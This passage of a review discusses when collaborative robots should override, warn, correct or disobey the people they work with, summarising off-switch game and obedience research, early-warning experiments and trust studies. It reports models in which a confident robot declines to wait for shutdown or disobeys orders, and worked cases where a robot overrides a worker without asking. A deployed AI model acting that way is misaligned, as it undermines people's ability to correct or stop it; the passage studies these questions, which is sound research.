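The tray has the same structure. Removing the seal corresponds to acting at once, leaving it to switching off, and asking to waiting. At *p* = 0.5 and *k* = 0, removal saves 105 seconds if the seal is wrong and wastes 55 if it is right, for an average gain of 25 seconds. If asking took no time and the worker were perfectly rational, the robot would remove only wrong seals, and the average gain would be 52.5 seconds. Asking is therefore better than removing the seal at once if it takes less than the difference, 27.5 seconds.

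People are not perfectly rational, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also modelled a noisily rational person, who makes mistakes but makes fewer of them when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative is

σ² × *R* − |μ| × *C*.

*R* measures how strongly the person's willingness to allow the action rises with its value, and *C* is the probability that the person reverses the robot's best guess. (Both symbols are simplified from the original.) The first term is what the robot gains by listening, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is what the robot would lose if the reversals were random, like a power cut. A robot that is very sure of its guess and thinks the person's choices are nearly random will not wait. In the paper's example, a self-driving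 car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that the argument clearly wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability, because the problem is the child's limited reasoning.

In their simulations, programming the robot to be less confident than the evidence warranted made it more likely to wait but less useful, and it lost more usefulness when it had more actions to choose from. At the tray, a robot that always halved its estimate of *p* would override fewer workers and let more leaking pumps through.

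*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders. The person and the robot want the same outcome, but only the person knows what makes an outcome good. The robot learns this from the orders and can disobey them. Disobeying an order is refusing rather than overriding, but the robot's inference is similar, because placing a part and giving an order are both choices that reveal something about what the person wants.

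Their main result is that blind obedience is optimal only if the person is perfectly rational. Otherwise, a robot that correctly infers the person's goals from all the orders so far and acts on that inference does at least as well on average as one that simply obeys. Over time it learns to follow only the orders that serve the person's goals. It has more to gain from disobeying an erratic person, but it also learns more slowly from one, because each order is weaker evidence of what the person wants.

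The comparison includes only how good the outcomes are, which amounts to setting *k* to zero unless those outcomes include the person's dislike of being disobeyed. A robot could therefore satisfy the theorem and still leave the person worse off by their own standards. For example, its refusal could save them 10 seconds when they would have given up 30 seconds to avoid being refused.

Both models also assume that the person knows everything relevant. At the tray, the camera might detect a hairline crack that the worker can't see, while only the worker knows that the supervisor has approved a substitute part. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that when each side knows something the other doesn't, always waiting for the person can be a mistake, even if the person is perfectly rational.

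In one example, a software assistant has code for deleting a user's files that suits either the old or the new version of the operating system. Only the assistant knows which version the code suits, and only the user knows which version the computer runs. A match is worth 3 points on the old system and 5 on the new one. Old code on the new system loses 1 point, while new code on the old system crashes the computer and loses 5. If the assistant always waits for approval, a user with the old system has to say no, because the risk of a crash outweighs the possible gain, and the average result is 1 point. If the assistant runs old code immediately and waits only with new code, the average rises to 1.75.

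This gives some support for letting a robot sometimes act without asking, but the example depends on the assistant being unable to tell the user what it knows. Garber and colleagues also proved that if one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make every decision. A robot that asks "remove this?" tells the worker little. If it shows an enlarged image of the crack, the worker can combine that with what they know about the substitution. But the proofs assume that answering takes the person no time or effort, and a detailed explanation takes longer than a yes-or-no question.

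### When the robot's model of the person is wrong

Milli and colleagues tested what happens when the robot misunderstands what the person cares about. In their simulations, each action had ten features that could matter to the person. A robot that considered extra, irrelevant features was more obedient than it needed to be, but still did better than a blindly obedient one. A robot that left out features that did matter disobeyed too often and could do worse than the blindly obedient one.

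Suppose, for example, that the worker fetches the seal from the far shelf because the near bin is above head height and they have a sore shoulder. If the robot's model contains only part types and time in seconds, the robot will interpret the walk as an error, and each further walk as more evidence that the worker plans badly. More data won't correct this, because the robot has no way to represent the real reason.

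Milli and colleagues suggest a check in which the robot obeys for an initial period, ten orders in their simulation, and counts how many of those orders it would have obeyed if each had been the first. A robot that estimates the person's goals by maximum likelihood should obey nearly every first order, because it picks the goals that best explain that order. If it would often have disobeyed, its model is probably missing something, and it should go on obeying. With this check, the robot did better when features were missing from its model and no worse when none were. Maximum likelihood also keeps a wrong assumption about how error-prone the person is from changing the robot's actions, which can happen under the theoretically optimal method.

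A cobot could use the first shift in the same way, recording which parts it would have removed without touching them. If those parts later pass inspection, the robot's model is wrong. But a check based on orders can't detect every kind of wrong model. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that human behaviour is far more complicated than the models robots commonly use to infer goals, such as noisy rationality, so those models may lead to false conclusions when applied to real people.

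In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), Carey made a related criticism of the off-switch result. The off-switch game is based on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which a robot tries to satisfy preferences that it must learn from a person. The robot waits because it has calculated that waiting is best, so an error in its beliefs can remove the reason to wait. *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the work, describes the alternative as a system that follows shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as the assumption that one small, verified module works correctly.

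This is a reason to give the pump-tray robot a stop button that works regardless of its estimates of *p* and *k*. If the cost rule also controls the button, the miscalculation that makes the robot take a good seal will also make it ignore the worker who tries to stop it.

### When a choice reflects limited ability

A worker may put a part in the wrong place by mistake, on purpose, or because they couldn't place it any better. For example, a worker with a hand tremor might try to press a seal flat but leave it slightly crooked. If the robot removed the seal, the worker would have to do the same difficult job again. It would help if the robot offered to press the seal flat instead.

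To tell these cases apart, the robot needs an idea of what else the person could have done, which researchers call the person's choice set. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper one. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will conclude that they like flashy packaging and paying more.

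Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors in small grid worlds where the person wanted to reach a goal and avoid lava. For every type of error they tested, the robot typically still found as good a plan as it would have with the correct choice set. But the rare failures could be severe. In the worst cases, the robot wrongly assumed that the person could choose the best option, and it didn't know about other options the person did have. It could then learn the opposite of what the person wanted.

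Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, applied the idea to assistive robot arms. In their example, a person uses a joystick to teach an arm to carry a cup of coffee. The person wants the cup upright, but the controls are so difficult that even their best attempt spills most of the coffee. If the robot assumes that they could have carried the cup perfectly, it concludes that they wanted to spill the coffee. If it compares the attempt only with clumsier ones the person could also have made, it finds that this one spilled the least and can infer that they wanted the cup upright.

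The robot will never know a person's abilities exactly, so Jonnavittula and Losey asked which error is safer. They proved that, when a person always chooses the best option available to them, a robot that overestimates their abilities can become certain of the wrong goal, while one that underestimates them learns nothing in the worst case. Waiting for the person to reveal their limits is impractical, because people teaching a task don't demonstrate their worst attempts. In one example, a person can either tilt a cup or turn it over completely. Even after 50 demonstrations, the robot has at most a 29% chance of having seen the cup turned over.

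To solve this, they generated the alternatives from the person's own demonstrations by adding small errors, leaving out some joystick inputs, or holding the inputs steadier. Ten students then taught a robot arm three tasks, including the coffee task, under handicaps the researchers built into the controls. The robot inferred the students' goals more accurately with this method than with one that assumed unlimited ability, and the students rated it higher. The evidence is encouraging but limited, since none of the handicaps came from a disability, and people with disabilities may have found ways of working that the generated alternatives don't include.

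A robot that overestimates the person's ability can reach a high *p* for the wrong reason and remove the part. If it underestimates their ability, it stays unsure, and the cost rule then usually favours asking. It is therefore better to assume too little ability than too much, provided that the robot uses this assumption to interpret the person's choices and not as a reason to take over.

Some choices reveal neither a preference nor a lack of skill. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models people who choose almost at random when they can barely tell two options apart. A worker who can't see the difference between two grades of seal may take either one, so the robot would learn nothing about the worker's wishes from the choice.

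### What the rule leaves out

A stopwatch can measure the other costs but not *k*. LookOut let users enter their own values for the outcomes or set the thresholds directly, and a cobot could do the same. With the costs above and no option to ask, a worker who wants removals only above *p* = 0.6 has in effect set *k* at 41 seconds. But few people have a clear sense of what a probability of 0.6 means for their work, so the worker may have picked a number that sounded reasonable.

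The robot could instead infer *k* from behaviour, such as how often the worker puts a removed part back. This runs into the choice-set problem, because a worker who leaves the pocket empty may have accepted the removal or may have been unable to get the part out of the scrap chute. Experiments that make people trade time against their sense of control measure *k* more directly, but their results may not carry over to a different job.

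It is also unclear when *k* should apply. The rule counts it for every override, including those that correct a real error. If the worker resents only false alarms, *k* should instead be added to *w*. At *k* = 30, undoing would then beat leaving above 0.45 instead of 0.53, and it would beat asking above 0.79, whereas under the current rule it never does. A single value of *k* also can't reflect whether the tenth override of a shift bothers the worker more than the first, or how each override affects the worker's trust in the robot.

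The treatment of consent is also too generous. Because *k* isn't added when the part is removed after a "yes", a worker who answers completely at random still seems worth asking when *k* = 30 and *p* is between about 0.44 and 0.62. These answers provide no information and only turn some overrides into removals that the worker has nominally approved. A designer who relied on the rule could therefore reduce the measured penalty for overriding people by collecting careless answers.

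Seconds may also be the wrong unit. Benavoli and colleagues allow for a person who judges options by several standards that don't combine into one score. If one option is better on the first standard and another is better on the second, the person may be unable to rank them. A worker who cares about both finishing early and doing the job their own way might have no exchange rate between the two. Any value of *k* would then reflect the designer's judgement rather than a measurement of the worker's preferences.

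If we give control a finite value, a large enough stake can always outweigh it, which is one source of the moral objection to putting a number on autonomy at all. Suppose a leaking pump would need 10,000 seconds of repairs instead of 120. Even with *k* = 30 and a worker who answers nine out of ten questions correctly, the robot should then remove the seal without asking once *p* passes 0.07. At that threshold, about 93 of every 100 seals it took from the worker would be the right ones.

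## Can a warning or a rearranged workspace prevent the error instead?

The cost rule applies once the seal is in pocket 3. If the robot acts earlier, there may be nothing to undo. It can warn the worker while the hand is still moving, rearrange the bench to make the step easier, or say what the worker should do. It can also act first and let the worker reverse the action, which is still an override but a less burdensome one. Researchers have tried all four, but they have tested only warnings in experiments where participants handled real objects.

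### Warning before the piece lands

The system in *TanCRAFT* watches people assemble a tangram, a puzzle in which seven flat pieces form a picture such as a swan. It divides the picture into two parts, such as an animal's head and body, and counts the shapes that each part still needs. It can't compare each move with a fixed next step because people can place the pieces in any order. A piece is a mistake if it goes into a part that needs no more pieces of that shape, such as a second small triangle in a head that needs only one. The system doesn't count a crooked piece as a mistake if it is in the right part.

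No robot takes part. The system has a camera above the table, a screen and a loudspeaker, and it works in four steps:

1. It locates the pieces and the person's hands in the camera image.
2. It estimates which part of the picture each placed piece belongs to.
3. From the last second of movement, it forecasts where the piece in the person's hand will go during the next second.
4. It estimates how likely the piece is to end up in each part. If the likeliest part has no room for the piece, and its probability is at least 0.55, the system gives a warning.

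Otherwise it stays silent. The fourth step also allows for the person not placing the piece at all, for instance because they are only turning it round. A higher probability for this leaves less for the two parts, which makes a warning less likely.

The researchers fixed the 0.55 threshold before their experiment and afterwards checked it on recorded sessions in which people had worked without early warnings. Pieces entered a new part 498 times in these sessions, and 96 of those moves were mistakes. The system predicted 77% of the mistakes, but only 45% of its warnings were correct, so it caught about 74 mistakes and raised about 90 false alarms. Other thresholds gave a worse balance between catching mistakes and avoiding false alarms.

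A warning with a confidence of 0.55 therefore has about a 45% chance of being right, not 55%. A robot that used 0.55 as *p* in the cost rule would overestimate that chance. With 0.45 and the costs from the pump tray, it should ask before removing anything. If an arm had pulled the piece away at every warning, people would have lost more correct pieces than wrong ones. A false warning probably only makes them hesitate for a moment.

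In the experiment, 20 new participants each assembled four animals, with up to four minutes for each. They received different feedback each time: none, a warning after each mistake, a warning before an expected mistake, or a continuous tone that grew louder as a mistake became more likely. The table gives averages per animal. Workload scores come from a standard questionnaire, and lower is better.

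| Feedback | Mistakes | Success rate | Time (s) | Workload | Warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.90 | 45% | 193.8 | 3.63 | 0 |
| After a mistake | 1.95 | 50% | 172.9 | 3.20 | 1.20 |
| Before a mistake | 0.90 | 70% | 148.5 | 3.05 | 2.75 |
| Continuous tone | 0.75 | 70% | 170.1 | 3.32 | 1.85 |

People made significantly fewer mistakes with early warnings than with late ones or none. The gains in time, workload and success were significant only compared with no feedback, so the experiment doesn't show that early warnings save more time than late ones. The continuous tone prevented about as many mistakes as early warnings did, but led to higher average time and workload.

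Participants heard 2.75 early warnings and made 0.90 mistakes per animal. Some of those warnings were false alarms and others prevented a mistake, but nobody can tell from these totals how many there were of each, because a successful warning prevents the mistake that would have shown it was needed. A robot that overrides people before they finish a step has the same problem, so it can't learn its false-alarm rate just by counting the errors that remain.

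### When the order is fixed

*TRAFA* (Mokhtar, Doorenbos and colleagues, 2026) tested early warnings on a simpler task. Twenty people saw a sequence of seven colours for one second and then had to stack seven toy blocks in that order. Because the order is fixed, the system can use a simple rule. It warns the person if their hand is about to reach the base plate and the last block they touched isn't the next colour in the sequence.

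Participants built the stack without a wrong placement in 12.5% of trials without feedback, 15% with late warnings and 65% with early ones. The figure for late warnings is low partly because one wrong block counted as failure even if the participant then corrected it. A fairer measure is the average number of changes needed to turn the participant's sequence into the right one, which was 2.70 without feedback, 2.06 with late warnings and 0.74 with early ones.

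Early warnings did not shorten the job. Trials took about 47 seconds with either kind of warning and 33 seconds with none. Mokhtar and colleagues observed that people became more cautious and sometimes paused after an early warning. People without feedback may also have finished sooner because they didn't know they had anything to correct. A warning is more likely to save time when an error would cause a lot of rework, as a leaking pump would.

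The fixed order also made prediction much easier. On recorded trials, 99% of the system's predictions of the next block were correct. When the researchers adapted the same system to the tangram, only 25% of its warnings about mistakes were correct. These tests measure different things, but the gap is large enough to take seriously. The pump tray falls between the two tasks, because the worker can fill the pockets in any order but each pocket takes only one type of part.

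Both systems let people pick up a wrong piece without triggering a warning. Warning people as soon as they reached for the wrong block would give them more time to react, but it would also interrupt more people who were only trying things out. After the block experiment, 12 participants preferred early warnings, seven preferred late ones and one preferred none. One participant called the early sound warning "sometimes too aggressive".

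### Moving the glass instead of correcting the person

In *Predictive and Robust Robot Assistance for Sequential Manipulation*, Stouraitis and Gienger (2023) use a robot to make a person's own plan easier to carry out. In their main example, a person with one arm injured or holding a cane wants to pour a drink, but the glass is so far away that they would have to bend forward to fill it. The robot pushes the glass to where the person can pour in a more upright posture.

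The planner has two objectives in a strict order, which a mathematician would write as

lexmin {*c*₁(*x*), *c*₂(*x*)}.

Here *x* is the whole sequence of postures and object positions. The first cost, *c*₁, is low when the person can carry out the predicted steps without unnecessary movement. The second, *c*₂, measures the strain on their body. The planner minimises *c*₁ first, then reduces *c*₂ without increasing *c*₁.

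The person's plan comes first, and the robot may change only what the plan leaves open. Suppose the person is going to pick up the bottle, pour, put the bottle down and pick up the glass. The glass has to stand upright on the table, but the plan doesn't specify where, so the robot can choose the spot. It can't make the person pick up the glass first, even if that would be much better for their back. Under a strict order, unlike the cost rule, no reduction in strain, however large, can justify changing the plan.

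This protection depends on a correct prediction, and the method assumes that the order of actions is known. It can handle several possible futures if someone specifies them in advance. In one simulation, a wheelchair user might pick up a mug with either hand and then pass it to the other, and the planner finds one position for the mug that works in both cases. But it can't discover a sequence that nobody listed. If the person is following one, the robot will arrange the workspace for a plan they don't have and may push the glass into their way. And if they put the glass in its old place on purpose, moving it overrides their choice, even if the robot's plan is helpful.

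Under the strict order, the robot also protects the worker's plan when it is mistaken. If a robot with these objectives predicts that the worker will reach for the wrong seal, it would make that seal easier to reach. Rearranging objects in this way could prevent errors caused by an awkward posture, such as a spilled drink, but not errors caused by a wrong choice. To guide the worker to the right seal, the robot would have to give the order sheet priority over the worker's predicted plan.

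In a demonstration with a real robot, the person's score for postural strain fell from 4–5 to 2–3 on a scale that starts at 1. Stouraitis and Gienger otherwise relied on simulations and did not run a study with participants. Their results show that the robot can find a better place for the glass, but not whether people spill less or how they feel when a robot moves their things.

### Insisting by action or by speech

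When a person and a robot disagree about how to do a task, the robot can also state its preferred way. Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues (2017) studied this in earlier work, *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*, in which a person and a robot carry a table out of a room. They can turn the table so that the robot faces either the door or the room. Facing the door is better because the robot's sensors can detect the exit only from that position, but the person doesn't know this. If the two try to turn the table in opposite directions, it doesn't move, so a robot that insists on its own direction overrides the person by blocking the turn they chose.

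The planner describes each person with two probabilities. *Adaptability* is the chance that the person will switch to the robot's way after such a clash, and *compliance* is the chance that they will switch after a spoken command. Like the Waterloo planner, it infers these hidden values from what the person does. It is a form of POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process), a model for choosing actions when part of the situation is hidden.

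For example, suppose the robot starts by treating adaptabilities of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 as equally likely, so its average estimate is 0.5. (The real planner started from estimates based on earlier participants.) If the person refuses to switch, the estimate falls to 0.25, and a second refusal lowers it to 0.17. As the estimate falls, insisting becomes less worthwhile, and the robot tries a command or gives in.

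The rewards also limit how long the robot insists. The better way of carrying the table is worth 20 points and the worse way 15, and each step of delay reduces the value by 10%. After two steps of delay, the better way is still worth 16.2 points, but after three only 14.6. Even if the robot were certain that the person would switch after three clashes, it would do better to give in at once.

Nikolaidis and colleagues tested three versions of the robot online with 151 people, who watched videos and clicked buttons to choose their moves. The researchers encouraged them to choose the worse way first by making it look closer. When the robot insisted only through its actions, 60% switched to the better way. When it could also say "I think I know the best way of doing the task", 79% switched, though this difference was not statistically significant. When it could instead give a command, such as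 "Let's rotate the table clockwise", everyone switched.

Participants rated the commanding robot about as trustworthy as the silent one. The researchers could not establish that the same was true of the robot that claimed to know best, and one participant said, "he thinks that he knows better than me". Removing "I think" from the robot's sentence made no significant difference, and people still doubted it. Nikolaidis and colleagues point out that participants could not check the claim, and suggest that the robot could give a more informative reason, such as that it can't see the door.

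The 100% result for commands needs some caution. The commanding robot could also insist by action, and some participants switched before it had said anything, so speech alone did not produce it. Clicking a different button is also much easier than changing direction while carrying a real table. People obeyed without knowing why the robot's way was better, so they might have obeyed a mistaken robot just as readily. At the pump tray, a worker who removed a sound seal because the robot said to would end up with a wrong tray, even though the robot had not overridden them.

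In the group's pilot studies, several people wanted to impose their own preference and lost trust in a robot that did not adapt to them.

### Acting first and letting the person reverse it

A household robot can also move things without being asked and leave the person to put them back. Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, present a framework for robots that must work out for themselves what a person needs. For example, a robot that has learned someone's routine might put a cereal bowl on the table before breakfast. This overrides the person's choice if they left the bowl on the counter on purpose, but not if they hadn't thought about it yet.

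The framework compares a day with the robot to the same day without it. The robot's contribution is Δ*V* − Δ*C*, the change in the value of what gets done minus the change in the effort it takes. In the simulations, the person's goals stay almost the same, so the main result is the number of actions the robot saves, which is the number the person can skip minus the number they need to reverse the robot's work.

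Patel and Chernova tested several robots in three simulated households with two kinds of simulated person. One keeps to a scripted routine and fetches each object from wherever the robot has left it. The other uses a language model to decide whether to allow the robot's move, undo it, or redirect the object to where the person will need it next.

The results depended heavily on how the person was simulated. Compared with having no robot, an existing method called STREAK saved a scripted person 20% of their actions but added 160% when a language model played the person. The researchers' own method, GAP, saved 31% with the scripted person and 18% with the language model. GAP learns from reversals, so after the person rejects a placement, it is less likely to try that placement again that day.

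GAP acts on weak evidence. It considers any move with a confidence above 0.1, although it also takes into account the timing and how often the person has accepted similar moves. With the language model, 62% of its moves towards the person's current goal and 53% of its preparations for later goals were correct. This many errors are acceptable because reversing a move counts as one ordinary action, so *k* is zero in the cost rule. If people dislike finding their things moved, the best threshold would be higher.

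Before anyone has to live with a robot, a simulation in which a language model stands in for the person can show how the robot's mistakes build up. Once the robot has put the bowl in the wrong place, both it and the person face a situation that isn't in recordings of the person's normal day. STREAK scored 0.68 on such recordings, on a combined measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, but only 0.002 with the language model responding.

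A language model standing in for a person can't show how often real people would reverse the robot's actions. The model is prompted to minimise its own effort and to undo a move only if leaving the object there would do harm or if it has no foreseeable use for the object. A real person might put a mug back because they want to decide where their mugs go. One of the prompt's worked examples also conflicts with these instructions, because the stand-in puts a plate back instead of taking it straight to the sink, where it will soon need it. The results may partly reflect these details of the prompt.

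The prompt also states each move the model has to judge, so the stand-in never overlooks one. A real person might notice a move only when they can't find the bowl. The stand-in also can't switch the robot off, as most people surely would if it more than doubled their work. Patel and Chernova say that studies with real users are still needed to validate this approach.

### When these means fail

A warning needs time. People typically take 200 to 300 milliseconds to react to something they see, and in the check of *TanCRAFT*, a warning counted as useful only if it came at least 440 milliseconds before the mistake. If the bin is right next to pocket 3, the worker may finish the movement before the system can make a reliable forecast. If a crack becomes visible only when the seal is in the pocket, the system can't warn the worker early. A late warning still helps if the worker can take the seal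 out, but not if the glue has set. Speech and rearrangement need even more time. The glass-moving planner takes one or two seconds to find a solution, and then the robot still has to move the glass.

People may also miss a warning. In the block experiment, participants said they had to look for the warnings on the screen but could hear the sound without looking away from the blocks. Many preferred to have both, although the type of signal made no significant difference to their performance. Sound could lose its advantage in a loud factory.

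*TanCRAFT* cites earlier research which found that frequent false alarms can make people ignore the real ones. As with the seal detector, a larger share of the alarms are false when errors are rare. In the recorded tangram sessions, the system gave false alarms for about 22% of the correct moves. If it performed equally well with a skilled worker who makes a mistake in only 1% of moves, it would give about 29 false alarms for every mistake it caught. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the system would miss more mistakes. Neither warning experiment kept people at the task for much longer than 20 minutes, so we can't tell from them how soon a worker would start ignoring the alarms.

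Some people notice a warning but can't act on it. Someone with limited arm control may be unable to stop or redirect a movement in half a second, and someone who can't speak may be unable to answer a question. Moving objects in advance works better for them because it requires no response. The worst option for them is a robot that acts first and relies on them to undo what it did. Someone who can't lift a glass can't put it back, so they need another way to reverse the robot's action, such as a switch that makes the robot return the glass.

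A robot that must use the least intrusive means doesn't have to rely on a warning that has no chance of working. If the person can't respond in time and rearranging the objects wouldn't help, the first threshold in the cost rule applies again, with *p* based on how often the robot's alarms are right.

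## Do people trust a robot that corrects or disobeys them?

The cost rule does not include any effect of an override on trust. Even a correct override might reduce trust, because the person learns that the robot will act against their choice. Trust rose in the Waterloo experiment, but the robot removed too few blocks to show how removals affected trust. The next closest evidence comes from robots that disobey a request in a game or contradict what a person believes, and from robots that lost a partner's trust by making mistakes.

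### Disobeying for a better result

*The Influence of Robot Autonomy on Sense of Control and Trust* (Woźniak, De Tommaso and colleagues, 2026) reports four online experiments that used a simple game. Participants chose a box, and a robot avatar went to collect it for points. The researchers described some robots as autonomous, and these could disobey. One kind disobeyed to get the participant a better result (helpful autonomy), and another disobeyed but got the same result as the participant's own choice (same-outcome autonomy). At the pump tray, the second kind would replace the worker's sound seal with another sound seal. Both kinds replaced the participant's choice with their own, which is closer to overriding than refusing a command is.

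The first two experiments also included a robot that always obeyed and one that behaved randomly. The last two divided helpful disobedience by whether the robot disobeyed to win extra points or to avoid losing them. Removing a cracked seal is most like avoiding a loss, while changing the worker's plan to save time is more like seeking a gain.

After the task, participants played a trust game. In the usual version, a person decides how much money to give a partner, who may or may not return some of it. The game measures how much money people will risk, which may differ from how much trust they report in a questionnaire.

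Participants generally trusted the helpful robot more than the same-outcome robot, except when the robot avoided losses unreliably. This exception matters for overrides because false alarms make a robot unreliable at preventing errors.

This comparison can't show that people trust a helpful disobedient robot more than an obedient one, because both robots disobeyed. *Robot autonomy in human-robot interaction*, a summary of the research project, adds that trust depended on whether the robots used their autonomy to help or acted unpredictably, and did not simply fall as they acted more independently.

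Woźniak and colleagues also report that trust was unrelated to perceived control. The article's *Supplementary Materials S3* lists 14 correlations between the two, one for each robot in each experiment. Only two are statistically significant (0.46 and 0.36), both for the same-outcome robot. However, judging by the p-values, each experiment had only about 40 participants, so a correlation had to exceed about 0.31 to be significant. Eleven of the 14 correlations are positive, so a weak relationship may exist that the experiments were too small to detect.

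In the last two experiments, people who felt more in control with the robot that sought extra points also felt more in control with the one that avoided losses (correlations of 0.85 and 0.82). Their trust in the two robots was almost uncorrelated (0.05 and −0.01). People may have judged each robot separately, or the trust game may be a noisy measure. Either way, a designer shouldn't infer trust from a control rating, since a worker may feel in control of a robot without trusting it, or the reverse.

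Control ratings also depended on which other robots participants had seen. When the experiment included the obedient and random robots, people felt more in control with the same-outcome robot than with the helpful one. Without those robots, they felt more in control with the helpful one. A worker's rating of a new cobot may therefore depend partly on whether their last one always obeyed.

### When the average describes nobody

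Ratings of the helpful robot's cooperativeness fell into two groups, as did ratings of joint agency, the feeling of acting together with the robot. Woźniak and colleagues suggest that the same helpful disobedience can produce two quite different attitudes. Some people may see a partner that improves their result, while others may see a robot that ignores them.

A designer who looks only at average ratings could miss a split in opinion. Suppose 20 people rate the robot's cooperativeness at 6 out of 7 and another 20 rate it at 2. The average is 4, which looks neutral, although nobody gave that rating. If a new feature raises the first group's rating to 7 and lowers the second group's to 1, the average stays at 4 and the feature seems to have had no effect.

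A robot that uses the cost rule could also make mistakes if it relied on an average. The experiments didn't measure *k*, the value a person puts on not being overridden. Suppose it splits in the same way, with half the workers at 0 seconds and half at 60. With the earlier costs and no option to ask, the robot should remove a seal from the first group above *p* = 0.34 and from the second above 0.72. A designer who used the average *k* of 30 seconds would set the threshold at 0.53 for everyone. The robot would then leave seals that the first group would want removed when *p* is between 0.34 and 0.53, and remove seals that the second group would rather keep when *p* is between 0.53 and 0.72.

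Designers should therefore look at the distribution of ratings before averaging them, and find out why people disagree. Some people may see the robot as a competitor. In the second and third experiments, people who rated a helpful robot as more competitive trusted it less, with correlations between −0.33 and −0.39. There was no significant relationship in the first and fourth experiments. A cobot could avoid the problem by letting each worker choose whether it asks first.

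### Correcting what a person has seen

In a game with points, people can easily see whether a robot's disobedience helped them. Correcting a false belief is harder, because the person thinks they are right. In *Can You Handle The Truth?*, Hellou, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2025) tested such corrections in person with 98 participants and Pepper, a humanoid robot.

Each participant drew a piece of paper with a colour sequence on it and saw a red, a green and a blue ball go into three boxes. While the participant filled in a questionnaire outside the room, the experimenter secretly swapped two of the balls. The participant then asked Pepper for the balls in the order of the sequence. Pepper had to work out the sequence and pointed to a box each time. If the participant objected because they thought the balls were still in their original boxes, Pepper either explained that their belief was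 wrong (50 participants) or complied (48 participants). Participants could always reject the correction, so Pepper never overrode them.

Only eight of the 50 participants in the corrected group (16%) accepted the robot's correction. The procedure led to the right sequence only for those who accepted it, so those eight succeeded and nobody in the other group did. Hellou and colleagues did not test this difference statistically, and the study's design largely determined it, because a robot that goes along with a false belief will repeat the error.

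If Pepper had overridden people, all 50 could have succeeded, since it was always right about the boxes. This is an argument for overrides, because even a correct explanation may leave most errors in place. But a mistaken robot that overrode people would have imposed its error on all 50, including the 42 who rejected the correction.

Correcting people had no detectable effect on trust. Participants rated their trust in the robot's performance and in its moral qualities, such as honesty. The two groups differed by about 0.16 standard deviations on performance (p = .44) and 0.06 on moral trust (p = .75), calculated from the published test results. Perceived social competence didn't differ significantly either. The groups differed by about 0.22 standard deviations on competence (p = .28) and 0.07 on warmth (p = .75), and their discomfort ratings were similar.

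These results don't show that correcting people has no effect on their trust. Hellou and colleagues state that their sample gave them an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.25 standard deviations. The standard calculation for two groups of this size gives about 0.57, so the study could easily have missed a smaller gain or loss in trust.

The eight people who accepted the correction rated the robot about 1.75 points higher on moral trust than the 42 who rejected the correction. Surprisingly, they also agreed more strongly that it had followed their instructions. Hellou and colleagues suggest that successful correction may increase moral trust, but people who already trusted the robot may have been more willing to accept its correction. The size of the difference is also very uncertain because one group had only eight people.

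Participants' comments help explain why so many refused. Some were "surprised and suspicious" when Pepper corrected them, and others trusted the experimenter more than the robot. Several said a fuller account of what had happened would have been more persuasive. Those who accepted often said they generally trusted technology to be precise. *Effects of Perceived Robot Autonomy and Personal Differences on Trust*, another experiment with Pepper, also found that people's existing attitudes to robots were associated with their trust. Changing the robot's apparent autonomy affected ratings of its sincerity but no other aspect of trust.

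### Contradicting what a person remembers

In the online experiment reported in *Who Should I Believe?* (Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues, 2025), people were much more willing to believe the robot. The 176 participants watched a video of a family healthcare robot telling its user to take their medication at 4 pm. The user remembers the time as 5 pm. Participants imagined being the user and decided what to do.

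Of the participants, 113 chose the robot's time, 53 chose the remembered time, and ten gave another answer. Excluding those ten, 68% chose the robot's time, significantly more than half. Participants' choices depended strongly on why they thought the times differed.

| Most likely reason, according to the participant | Participants | Followed the robot |
|---|---|---|
| The user misremembered or made another mistake | 63 | 87% |
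| The clocks or the time zone had changed | 16 | 63% |
| The robot had a fault, wrong information or new settings | 35 | 46% |
| Somebody else had changed the information | 35 | 34% |

Wang and colleagues also varied how much the robot explained and how sociable it was. When the user questioned the time, one version of the robot repeated its information, while the other gave details from its records, which mentioned an iPad on the family's shared account. With the fuller explanation, the share of participants who blamed the user fell from 50% to 22%, and the share who thought someone else had changed the information rose from 5% to 35%.

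But the explanation did not significantly change people's decisions. Among those who chose one of the two times, 63% followed the robot that explained itself and 73% followed the one that did not. Trust ratings didn't differ significantly between the versions, or between people who followed the robot and people who followed the user's memory. Making the robot friendlier did not significantly change trust or decisions either.

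Wang and colleagues see a tendency to trust the robot too much. But the video never shows the correct time, and a written record can be more reliable than memory, so many of the participants who followed the robot may have been reasonable. Of the 70 people who blamed the robot or somebody else's changes, 28 still chose the robot's time. This is better evidence of excessive trust, but it isn't conclusive, since another family member might have changed the schedule for a good reason.

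The two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure why Pepper persuaded so few people and the healthcare robot so many. One likely reason is the strength of the evidence against the robot. Pepper's partners had themselves seen the balls go into the boxes a few minutes earlier, while the people watching the video had to rely on somebody else's memory. If evidence has the same effect at the tray, a worker who has just inspected a seal will resist a correction, but one who is unsure of a part number will accept it, even if the robot is wrong. A designer therefore can't assume that a worker who is asked will catch the robot's mistakes.

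### When a cobot fails

Glawe, Kremer and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Human Autonomy after Cobot Failures*, studied a robot that clearly fails, whereas the robot in the experiments above was right or might have been. Thirty-nine people worked with a cobot in a virtual-reality warehouse. When they pulled a lever, the cobot was supposed to take a package from a shelf and hand it over. It did so in two tasks but failed in the other four, and the participant then had to climb a staircase and fetch the package.

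In the mild failure, the gripper stopped working. In the severe one, the cobot knocked over another shelf. After half of the failures, a screen next to the cobot displayed what had happened and what participants should do next.

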